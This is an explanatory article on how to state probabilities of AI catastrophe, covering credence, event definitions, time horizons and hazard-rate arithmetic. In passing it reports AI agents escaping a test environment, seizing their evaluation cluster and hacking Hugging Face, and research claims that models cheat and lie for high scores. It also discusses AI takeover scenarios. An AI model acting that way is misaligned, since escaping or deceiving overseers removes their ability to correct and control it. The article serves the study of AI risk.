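# How to State the Probability of an AI Catastrophe: Event, Time Horizon, Conditions and Basis

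## What a probability of AI catastrophe says

A probability of AI catastrophe is someone's estimate, usually a percentage, of the chance that artificial intelligence will kill all humans, take control from them or do comparable and lasting damage. People who worry about AI have shared such estimates with each other since at least 2009. In September 2026, one of them became front-page news. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%.

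On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Fortune (2026) reported two days later that the post had over 150 million views. Hubinger, a former colleague, replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). This is Hubinger's own estimate, and Anthropic has assigned no such probability, as Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* points out.

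Coxon's statement differs from Hubinger's, though the two are easy to confuse. Coxon gave no probability. He was describing what other people believe, and his word "could" is consistent with a chance of one in a thousand or one in two. His date is about 2030 and Hubinger's is September 2036, although the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* says "this decade" when it summarizes the 10% figure.

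A day after Coxon's post, Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC programme *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, whether he agreed with Hubinger's estimate for the next ten years. Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and said "Yes" when she repeated his words, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* (2026) reports that in the same interview he said it would be very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%, and that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) reports that he had also shortened his own timescale from 30–50 years to 10–20, and now to ten years or perhaps less.

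This was one of several figures from Hinton. The essay *The Problem* quotes him giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years and, in 2024, a risk of more than 50%. The higher number was his own impression, which he lowered to 10–20% after allowing for the views of people who disagreed with him. In October 2026 he again gave 10–20%, this time over the next few decades, in a *Guardian* interview relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had complained that the number was not based on science or research. Hinton replied that he wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening, not to make a prediction. He compared it to a car that nobody would get into after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

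Hinton defends the number but also says that nobody knows how to arrive at it. Whether he can consistently do both depends on what the number represents.

### Credence and frequency

Some probabilities come from counting. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against giving probabilities of AI doom, starts with Graunt because anyone could repeat his calculation from the same records. His 36% is a frequency, the number of times something happened divided by the number of times it could have happened.

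Nobody can do that calculation for human extinction, because it has never happened and can happen only once. Hubinger's 10% is therefore a credence, or subjective probability, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1, given what they know. Someone with a credence of 10% in a claim is exactly as confident in it as they would be of drawing the black ball, without looking, from an urn that holds nine white balls and one black one. Philosophers often explain credence through the bets a person would accept, but that works badly here because nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that humans will go extinct. Hubinger said *more* than 10%, so his credence could be 11% or 60%.

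A credence can still be connected to frequency through the person who holds it. The Cosmos Institute gives the example of a superforecaster, a generalist with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, who assigns 17% to hundreds of different events. If about 17% of them happen, the forecaster's 17% estimates have proved reliable, even though each event was a one-off. But this reliability is the forecaster's, shown on questions that resolved soon, and it may not carry over to a question about human extinction.

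The theory of credence requires a person's probabilities to be consistent. Someone who assigns a 10% probability to AI causing human extinction within ten years must assign 90% to it not doing so. They also cannot assign a higher probability to "AI kills all humans by 2036" than to "AI kills all humans by 2050", because if the first is true, the second is too. Hinton's estimates of 10% within a decade and 10–20% within a few decades meet this requirement.

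There is also a rule for changing one's mind, Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in odds. A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. On meeting new evidence, a person multiplies the old odds by a factor that measures how much better the evidence fits the claim than its denial:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false)

Two researchers can agree on the weight of new evidence and still give very different probabilities of catastrophe, because they started from different ones. Suppose one starts at 1% for extinction by AI within a decade and the other at 10%. Both read about the AI agents that broke out of a test environment at OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both judge such an incident four times as probable if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The first researcher's odds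 rise from 1:99 to 4:99, which is a probability of 3.9%. The second's rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or about 31%. The gap between them grows from 9 percentage points to 27, although neither has made a mistake.

The two researchers differ because they chose different starting points, which arithmetic cannot supply. People often choose a starting point by looking at similar past cases, but they first have to decide which cases are similar. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that this problem affects every interpretation of probability when it is applied to a single event. The Cosmos Institute extends his point to AI, arguing that extinction could count as a new technology going wrong, a species-level catastrophe or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence, and that each description suggests a different number. The two researchers could also have disagreed about the factor of four, as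 real researchers surely would. The Cosmos Institute concludes that such figures are empty, and Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that they imply an expertise nobody has.

A credence need not count for less than a frequency when there is a decision to make. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes how differently 10% is understood inside and outside AI labs. Inside a lab, it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. Outside, people hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The outsiders' reading seems more reasonable. If Hubinger is as confident of extinction as of drawing the black ball, the aircraft comparison is fair, and if he only means that he cannot rule extinction out,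 10% is the wrong way to put it. The aircraft figure is steadier, though, because a failure rate based on thousands of flights barely changes after one more flight, while a credence about AI may change a lot after one more incident.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers shows how someone can use a credence in a decision without having settled on one. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he says he does not really know how worried he ought to be, but he still calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. Eight million is one thousandth of the world's population, so he must mean a tenth of a percentage point. Lowering a 10% risk by 0.1% of its value would save a tenth as many lives in expectation.

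### p(doom)

"p(doom)", written in the notation of probability theory, is someone's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, often given without a date or definition. The programmer Tim Tyler may have been the first to write the term, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, the forum of an online community that calls itself rationalist. It began as something of an in-joke there and among AI researchers. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public about AI.

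Most of the estimates below come from *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), which collected them for general readers in the week of Hubinger's post. Yudkowsky's and Andreessen's estimates come from the Cosmos Institute.

- Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher: 99.99%
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: roughly 95–100%
- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic: 10–25%
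- Elon Musk: around 20%
- Geoffrey Hinton: 10–20%
- Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs: no figure, but "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust
- Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist: 0%

Less famous researchers disagree too. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey in which the median respondent put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 10%. A quarter of respondents put it at 1% or below, and a quarter put it at 25% or above.

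Some of this spread is real disagreement, and no choice of definitions will reconcile Yudkowsky with Andreessen. Andreessen's credence of zero is logically consistent, although the Cosmos Institute calls it a logical impossibility, but no evidence can ever shift it, because zero odds multiplied by any number are still zero. Some of the spread also comes from people answering different questions. Scribner notes that "doom" means literal extinction to some people, and to others the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", as he told Axios in 2025. He and Hinton might agree exactly about extinction and still publish different numbers. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

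### Event, forecast horizon, condition and basis

Statements about the probability of AI catastrophe often use three terms for future AI. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work, though exact definitions differ. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. A person may think AGI is close and superintelligence is remote, so the probability they give can depend on which one the forecast assumes.

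A complete forecast has four parts. The event is what might happen. The forecast horizon is the period within which it must happen. The condition is whatever the forecaster assumes to be true, for example that someone builds superintelligence or that governments pass no new regulation. The basis is the evidence and method the forecaster used to reach the number.

Hubinger's forecast is about AI killing all humans, a much narrower event than "doom". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilization and from permanent disempowerment, in which humans may live on in comfort with no say over their future. A forecaster could easily give the three very different probabilities. Hubinger wrote that AI "could" kill all humans and then that "it" is above 10%, which taken literally might mean the chance that AI becomes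 able to do so. Nearly everyone has read him as giving the chance that it happens, which is the natural reading. His forecast covers the ten years from September 2026.

He stated no condition. Readers usually take a probability given without one as an overall probability, which averages over every future the speaker thinks possible, including those in which nobody builds superintelligence and those in which governments stop the race. Someone who gave the same 10% on the assumption that development continues at full speed could think the overall risk is much lower.

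The sentence also gave no basis for the probability. Hubinger wrote afterwards that today's chatbots carry a low risk of extinction, and that he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic has said this process is going faster than it expected. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. These are reasons for concern, and they indicate which future he has in mind, but they don't establish a number, because someone who accepted all of them could still say 3% or 40%. As MyJoyOnline noted, he also didn't explain in his post how AI would cause the deaths.

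Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and now sits on its board, has come closer to stating the event, time horizon, conditions and basis together. In a November 2026 interview by Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed development down. In lectures introduced by 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He based this second estimate on the grounds that present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, that none of the proposed remedies is dependable yet, and that the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover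 would.

Stating the parts separately lets a critic dispute Christiano's reading of the Hugging Face attack, or accept it and doubt that development will run unchecked. It also shows why multiplying his one-third by his one-half doesn't give the chance of an AI takeover within a year. The one-third is the chance that a sufficiently powerful AI exists by then, but the one-half covers a takeover at any time.

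## The event: loss of control, disempowerment, catastrophe and extinction

Christiano's 50% was for an AI takeover and Hubinger's 10% was for the death of every human. The numbers alone do not reveal which of them is more worried, because a takeover might leave most people alive. Most probabilities of AI catastrophe are about one of four events:

- Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems that matter to their future.
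- Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of the ability to decide its own future, whether or not people die.
- A catastrophe is an event that kills or gravely harms a very large number of people. How large depends on who is using the word.
- Extinction is the death of every human.

Extinction entails disempowerment, because nobody remains to decide anything. Anyone who gives extinction a probability of 10% must therefore give disempowerment at least 10%. Disempowerment does not entail extinction, since humans could lose their say over the future and survive. A terrorist with an obedient AI system could cause a catastrophe without any loss of control, or even extinction if the terrorist's weapon killed everyone. Disempowerment can also happen while somebody still controls the AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes among existential risks a totalitarian regime that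 nobody can ever remove. If that regime's AI obeyed a dictator, everyone else would have lost their say over the future.

Loss of control comes in degrees and can be temporary. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers, analyzes these degrees. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents took over the cluster of computers running their own evaluation. OpenAI had lost control of those agents, but humanity had not lost control of anything that would decide its future. In its introduction to Christiano's lectures, 80,000 Hours writes that the two main things missing from the attack were a view of humans as obstacles to overcome and an ambition to take over completely.

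Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals run the world as humans do today, and that a president who wanted to stop them would have no more success than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. This definition combines loss of control with disempowerment and does not specify how many people die. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards. He would still call a takeover terrible if nobody died, because it would end human self-determination.

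### How large is a catastrophe?

Published thresholds for a catastrophe vary widely. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Other thresholds are one million deaths and the death of 10% of the world's population, which is more than 800 million people. A person could therefore be nearly certain of an AI disaster that kills more than 50 people, as a single airliner crash can, and still think one that kills 800 million extremely improbable.

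The Forecasting Research Institute used the 10% threshold in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the general public. It asked about a catastrophe of that size from any source, one that AI directly causes, and a smaller AI harm event.

Grey and Segerie also use a threshold of about 10% of the world's population, but they count everyone a disaster affects, whether or not they die. One of their examples of a catastrophe, the influenza pandemic of 1918, killed 50–100 million people, roughly 3–6% of those then alive, so it would not qualify if only deaths counted. Their examples for AI include mass unemployment and the surveillance of hundreds of millions of people, neither of which has to kill anyone. Their definition also requires that humanity can eventually recover, and they use "existential" for cases in which it cannot.

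The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it as a risk that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe occurs if such a risk comes true. It can be extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of potential. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys several rival definitions of existential catastrophe.

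### Four hard cases

Definitions that classify human extinction the same way can still differ on futures in which people survive. The table applies five definitions to four possible futures.

| Future | Loss of control | Disempowerment | 10% of humanity dies | Extinction | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs rule and keep humans comfortable | Yes | Yes | No | No | Usually |
| Humans keep the solar system and AIs take the rest of the universe | Yes | Disputed | No | No | Usually |
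| Institutions hand decisions to AI until nobody can take them back | Yes | Yes | No | No | Usually |
| A person uses AI to release a pathogen | No | Only if civilization never recovers | Depends on the death toll | Only if nobody survives | Only if humanity never recovers |

Humans ruled by AIs have lost control, however well the AIs treat them. Whether rule by kind AIs is a takeover depends on which of Christiano's definitions applies. In 2023 he used the word only for a world in which humans had failed to build AIs that share their values or care a lot about helping them, so rule by kind AIs might not have counted. His 2026 definition has no such exception. It is also unclear whether this outcome meets Bostrom's definition, because AIs that humans built are also intelligent life that originated on Earth. If they did things humans would recognize as worthwhile, that life might have fulfilled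 its potential without humans in charge.

How people judge the solar system case, in which humanity is confined to one star, depends on what they think humanity had to lose. A civilization starting from Earth could reach about four billion galaxies, and humanity would lose nearly all of them. People alive today would lose nothing they now have, and some consider this a good outcome. I would count it as disempowerment if the AIs could take the solar system back whenever they liked, because humans would then live there only with the AIs' permission.

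A gradual handover of control to AI has no obvious date. Grey and Segerie class it as a systemic risk, which can build up without any single AI system behaving badly, as people come to depend on AI for work and thinking they used to do themselves. A government that takes advice from AI has not lost control if it can still dismiss the AI, but one that could no longer run its tax system or army without AI may have lost control years ago, and will find out only if it tries to take a decision back. Greaves discusses whether an existential catastrophe happens when humanity's prospects collapse or only if the future then turns out badly. On the first view, a gradual handover could already have caused a catastrophe without anyone noticing, whereas on the second nobody could yet say that one had happened.

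In the pathogen case, it is unclear whether AI caused the deaths. The AI system may have worked exactly as its makers designed it, and the person who released the pathogen may have needed it for only one step in twenty. A forecaster thinking of AIs with goals of their own will leave this case out, while one thinking of everything AI makes possible will include it, even though both could describe their number as the chance that "AI kills us".

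### How a low p(doom) can hide a high existential risk

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI kills nearly everyone, a 70% chance that AIs take almost the whole universe but leave humans alive and comfortable, and a 10% chance that humans stay in charge. If "doom" means mass death, this person's p(doom) is 20%. Their probability of an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense is 90%. A listener who hears only the 20% will probably assume that this person sees an 80% chance of a good outcome.

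Ben Mann of Anthropic put his "x-risk", short for existential risk, at 0–10% in an interview. If he meant only extinction, he could still be nearly certain that humans will lose most of their future. If he was using Bostrom's definition, which includes that loss, he is much more optimistic. Gowers avoids the ambiguity by telling his readers that he uses "x-risk" only for extinction by AI. The ambiguity may also explain part of the difference between Hinton's 10% and his "more than 50%", since *The Problem* quotes him giving the higher figure for "the existential threat" and not for the end of humanity.

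A p(doom) that counts only extinction could be much lower than the probability of an existential catastrophe, depending on whether AIs that had taken over would let humans live. Sparing humans would take very little of the universe's resources, so AIs that cared about them only slightly might let them live without giving them a large share. Christiano gave such slight concern as the main reason humans might survive a takeover. Other people find it hard to believe that an AI would escape human control, take nearly everything and still respect its former masters. If they are right, almost every existential catastrophe from AI would also be an extinction, and the two probabilities would be close.

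To tell readers what they expect to happen to the survivors, forecasters can say in one sentence whether permanent disempowerment counts as doom. Replacing Bostrom's word "existential" would not tell readers this, though the objection to his usage is reasonable. In ordinary English, an existential threat is a threat to something's existence, and few people worry about galaxies that nobody has visited.

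### Christiano's separate probabilities

Christiano gave a separate probability for each event in his 2023 post *My views on "doom"*, because he had seen people misinterpret numbers he quoted on a podcast. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI capable of making human labor obsolete. The last column of the table compares each figure with the p(doom) estimates of better-known people.

| Event | Probability | Quoted alone as his p(doom) |
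|---|---|---|
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover, within ten years of powerful AI | 11% | Near the bottom of Hinton's 10–20% |
| AI systems that humans built take over | 15% | In the middle of Hinton's range |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, with or without a takeover | 20% | The same as Musk's |
| AIs take over, including later AIs that other AIs built | 22% | Towards the top of Amodei's 10–25% |
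| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | Nearly a coin flip |

A journalist could accurately quote Christiano's "probability of doom" as 11% or as 46%. The figures do not conflict, because the events overlap. The 46% combines 22% for a takeover, 9% for most humans dying without one, for example in a more destructive war, and 15% for other permanent damage, such as a lasting dystopia or humanity driving itself crazy. None of these figures is a probability of extinction. Christiano used "most humans" to mean more than half, so his 20% is only an upper limit on the probability of extinction within those ten years and cannot be compared directly with Hubinger's estimate.

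He also warned that the numbers had half a significant figure and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. Only the 15% had much to do with his job, and he did not recommend relying on that number either.

Christiano's podcast remark shows how a probability can be distorted when people repeat it without specifying the event. He had put the chance of a takeover that kills a large part of humanity, perhaps the majority, at roughly 10–20%. Al-Sibai's headline, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, gives only the top of that range and calls the takeover an apocalypse.

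In November 2026 Christiano told Patel that the risk of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026) reports this under the title *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, although 5% or 15% would also fit Christiano's words. In his lectures, Christiano called the risk within three years high but declined to give an exact number. He seems much more worried than in 2023, when he gave 22% for a takeover at any time. He has not published new, separate figures for takeover, death and other lasting damage.

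Christiano gives a 50% chance of a takeover if people build AI as fast as they can. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) paraphrases this as a 50% chance that "things end disastrously", which is a broader event. In 2023, outcomes without a takeover made up 24 of the 46 percentage points Christiano gave to lasting damage. If he still thinks such outcomes are possible, his probability of a disastrous end must be higher than 50%.

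### Resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. For a forecast of rain, they might name a weather station and a minimum number of millimeters. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics to find out why they disagreed, and found that resolution criteria are much harder to write for an existential catastrophe.

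The institute first wanted a definition close to that of the philosopher Toby Ord, for whom an existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential. After interviews with experts, its staff could not find satisfactory criteria for lost potential or for a dystopia from which humanity never recovers, so they settled on extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues define such a collapse as annual world output staying below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars, or the human population staying below one million, for at least a million years, beginning before 2100.

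The criteria are useful because they ensured that all 22 people were forecasting the same event, even though nobody will ever check whether output stayed that low for a million years. But they exclude the first three hard cases in the table above. AIs could run an economy that grew enormously while humans had no say in it, and billions of people could live through the change. One critic told the institute that its definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe the critic expected from AI.

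The choice of event affected the answers. The skeptics' median was 0.12% for existential catastrophe and 1% when the institute asked instead about more than 60% of humans dying within a five-year period before 2100. The worried group's medians for the same two events were 20% and 32%.

To cover takeover, the institute also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future and dominate them at least as thoroughly as humans dominated other species in 2023. This definition is too broad, because it includes futures in which people gladly follow the advice of AIs that serve them well. It is also unclear how to count humans who have merged with AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues acknowledge in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that their definition may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

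Precise criteria can leave out what people fear most. Economic output and population are much easier to measure than self-determination, so a forecaster who insists on measurable events may carefully estimate the probability of the wrong one. A low probability of economic collapse could then falsely reassure people who are worried about losing control.

It is best to ask several questions, with narrower events nested inside broader ones. For example, Christiano's 46% for lasting damage to the future includes his 22% for a takeover, which includes his 11% for a takeover that kills most people within ten years. That leaves 24% for lasting damage without a takeover and 11% for a takeover that most people survive for at least the first decade. A critic who thinks AIs would spare humans can reject the 11% for mass death and still accept the 22% for a takeover.

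Rosenberg and colleagues tried a related approach, listing bad outcomes that could not happen together: extinction through AI, a 50% fall in population, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The probabilities of such outcomes can be added. The list still omits an outcome in which humans live comfortably under AI rule, since they would be alive and might report being happy.

Loss of control needs its own set of nested questions. The narrowest might be whether AI systems will keep running for a year while their developer and a major government are both trying to shut them down. A broader one would require only a month and only the developer. People could check the answers to both, but neither would cover a gradual handover, in which nobody tries to shut anything down. To cover that case, the institute's critic suggested asking whether the AIs in charge could easily kill or torture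 humans if they wanted to, and whether the people who put them in charge would come to regret it. Honest judges might disagree about the answers, but giving these vaguer questions a separate probability would keep them from making the others less precise.

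## The time horizon: why a probability needs a date

The time horizon can change the meaning of a probability as much as the choice of event does. Christiano's 11% for a takeover that kills most people covers the ten years after powerful AI arrives. His 22% for a takeover has no time limit, so it would include one in the year 3000.

A probability of catastrophe needs a date because the probability that an event has happened by a given date, called a cumulative probability, depends on which date is chosen. As the date moves further out, the probability can rise or stay level but never fall, and it need not approach 100%, since a danger can pass. Someone who gives a p(doom) of 10% without a date could mean 10% by 2030, in which case they believe humanity is in an emergency, or 10% by the year 3000, in which case they can consistently think that this decade is almost safe.

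A probability without a date isn't enough to choose a policy, because the right response depends on how soon the catastrophe might happen. An imminent threat might justify halting the training of new models this year, at enormous cost, while a remote one might justify funding research and waiting for better evidence. Limits on acceptable risk therefore specify a period. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that many frameworks for governing risk would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" and would normally require mitigation. The same 10% spread evenly over the rest of the century is about a fifteenth of that risk per year.

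IDM was reporting on *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. Assuming business as usual, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, above 10% for 18 of those risks. A regulator can compare each of those figures with the limit because the figures and the limit both cover five years.

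Undated figures also cannot be compared with each other. In video interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at no less than 10%, which he called absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports both figures without a date. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Irving gave no time horizon and compares his figure with that of Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Without a time horizon for Irving's figure, readers cannot tell whether he is more worried than Williams or far less.

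A probability without a date also doesn't show whether someone has changed their mind about timing. Someone whose feared date moved from 2036 to 2029 might have had a p(doom) of 20% throughout. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the worst fears among people who fear an AI takeover used to be about a time perhaps a decade away and are now about the next few years. Christiano has spoken of a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or the government falls, though Mother Jones calls such an early date an outlier even in that community.

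### Turning a probability into a yearly risk

Probabilities with different forecast horizons become comparable once they are converted to a hazard rate, the probability that the event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. The simplest conversion assumes that the rate, h, is the same every year. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − h, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself n times. If P is the probability that the event happens within those n years, the chance of getting through them is also 1 − P. Setting the two equal and solving for h gives

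h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

Hubinger's forecast covers 10 years, so n is 10. If we treat his "more than 10%" as exactly 10%, the tenth root of 0.9 is 0.9895, so h is about 1.05%. The table repeats this calculation for a 10% probability over two other horizons, counting from September 2026, and shows the cumulative probability if each yearly rate continued.

| Forecast | Hazard rate per year | Same rate to the end of 2030 | Same rate for ten years | Same rate to the end of 2100 |
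|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by the end of 2030 | 2.4% | 10% | 22% | 84% |
| 10% within ten years | 1.05% | 4.4% | 10% | 54% |
| 10% by the end of 2100 | 0.14% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 10% |

The yearly risk in the top row is about 17 times that in the bottom row, although the probability is 10% in all three forecasts. Hubinger's forecast ends in 2036. If the yearly risk stayed the same after that, humanity would be more likely than not to die out by 2100, though he has not claimed this.

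The conversion can also be used to test whether someone's forecasts are consistent. Hinton accepted 10% for the next decade and gave 10–20% for the next few decades. If "a few" means three, a constant yearly risk would bring the total to 27%, above the top of his range. Either he expects the yearly risk to drop after the first decade, or he answered two interviewers on different days without comparing his answers.

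Leaving out the date can also make the forecast with the lower annual risk look like the higher one. Suppose Irving meant 50% by 2100 and Nanda meant 10% within ten years. Irving's figure is five times Nanda's, but it works out to 0.93% a year, compared with 1.05% for Nanda's.

Dividing the probability by the number of years is an acceptable shortcut for finding the yearly risk when the probability is small. For Hubinger, it gives 1% a year instead of 1.05%. The shortcut fails for large probabilities. Dividing Williams's 70% over three years gives 23% a year, when the correct rate is 33%. A yearly risk of 23% adds up to only 55% after three years, because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the earlier years.

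### When the yearly risk changes

Few people who forecast AI catastrophe believe the rate is constant, although assuming so is convenient. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey of experts gave probabilities for three dates, which show how the rate changes between them. The median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years was 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and 0.08%, 1% and 2% if progress is slow.

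To find the rate between two dates, divide the chance of getting through to the later date by the chance of getting through to the earlier one, and proceed as before:

h = 1 − ((1 − P at the later date) ÷ (1 − P at the earlier date))^(1/n)

Here n is the number of years between the dates. For 2030 to 2050 under rapid progress, 0.95 ÷ 0.99 is 0.9596. The twentieth root of that is 0.9979, and subtracting it from 1 gives an annual rate of 0.21%.

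| Period | Yearly rate, rapid progress | Yearly rate, slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to the end of 2030 | 0.22% | 0.02% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.21% | 0.05% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.11% | 0.02% |

Under rapid progress, the yearly risk hardly changes until 2050 and then halves, even though the cumulative probability rises from 1% by 2030 to 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The ratio between the two scenarios also depends on the date. The institute says rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold.

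These rates may mislead, because each probability is a median of separate answers, and the expert in the middle for one date may not be in the middle for another. For example, one expert might give 0% by 2030 and 10% by 2050, a second 1% and 2%, and a third 4% and 5%. The medians are 1% and 5%, as in the rapid scenario, which suggests a rise of four percentage points. Yet the first expert expects a rise of ten points and the other two expect a rise of one. It would be safer to work out each expert's yearly rates first and then take the median of those.

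### How Hubinger's ten years became four

Even when a forecaster gives a time horizon, people who repeat the forecast can get it wrong. The Los Angeles Times article whose summary said "this decade", which ends in 2030, gave Hubinger's ten years correctly further down. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, a newsletter arguing that the number is "a hunch with a percent sign", quoted his sentence word for word but a few lines later described it as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". The shorter horizon raises the implied annual probability from 1.05% to 2.4%, or to three times Hubinger's figure if "by 2030" means before 2030 begins.

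Coxon may have caused the confusion. He wrote of "the end of the decade" in his post, and most articles quoted him and Hubinger together. L'Express made a different mistake when it kept the ten years but attributed the 10% to Coxon.

Shendruk also printed a table of well-known people's p(doom) with no dates. It lists Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, at more than 80%. Because that figure has no date, Hendrycks and Hubinger could agree about the risk in every year, even though their figures look very different. A constant risk of 1.05% a year passes 80% after about 150 years.

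Calendar dates stay clear when a forecast is quoted later, whereas readers may count "within the next decade" from the day they read it. Someone who finds Hubinger's sentence in 2029 may think it runs to 2039. A fixed date also shows that the probability should change as time passes. If Hubinger's yearly risk estimate is constant and he learns nothing new, his 10% for the period to September 2036 should fall to about 9% by September 2027, because one of the ten years will have passed.

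### What AI researchers say when the question changes

The most widely quoted dates and probabilities from AI researchers come from surveys that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Much of the survey was about "high-level machine intelligence", a demanding version of AGI that is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

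Each researcher was randomly assigned one of two kinds of question. Some gave the probability that this level would be feasible within a fixed number of years. Others gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Both versions should produce the same curve, but the first group reached a 50% probability after 34 years and the second after 17. Grace and colleagues had seen the same effect in earlier rounds. They do not know which version is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally to get their published date of 2047.

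The gap is just as plain in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the medians:

| Probability of high-level machine intelligence | Asked for a date | Asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 40 years |

The median researcher asked about the next 20 years gave a probability of 30%, but the median researcher in the other group put the date of even odds exactly 20 years away. Probabilities of catastrophe may well show the same inconsistency. Someone who gives a 5% risk over the next ten years might name a date five years away if asked instead when the risk will reach 5%. Forecasters can check themselves by answering both questions and working out why the answers differ.

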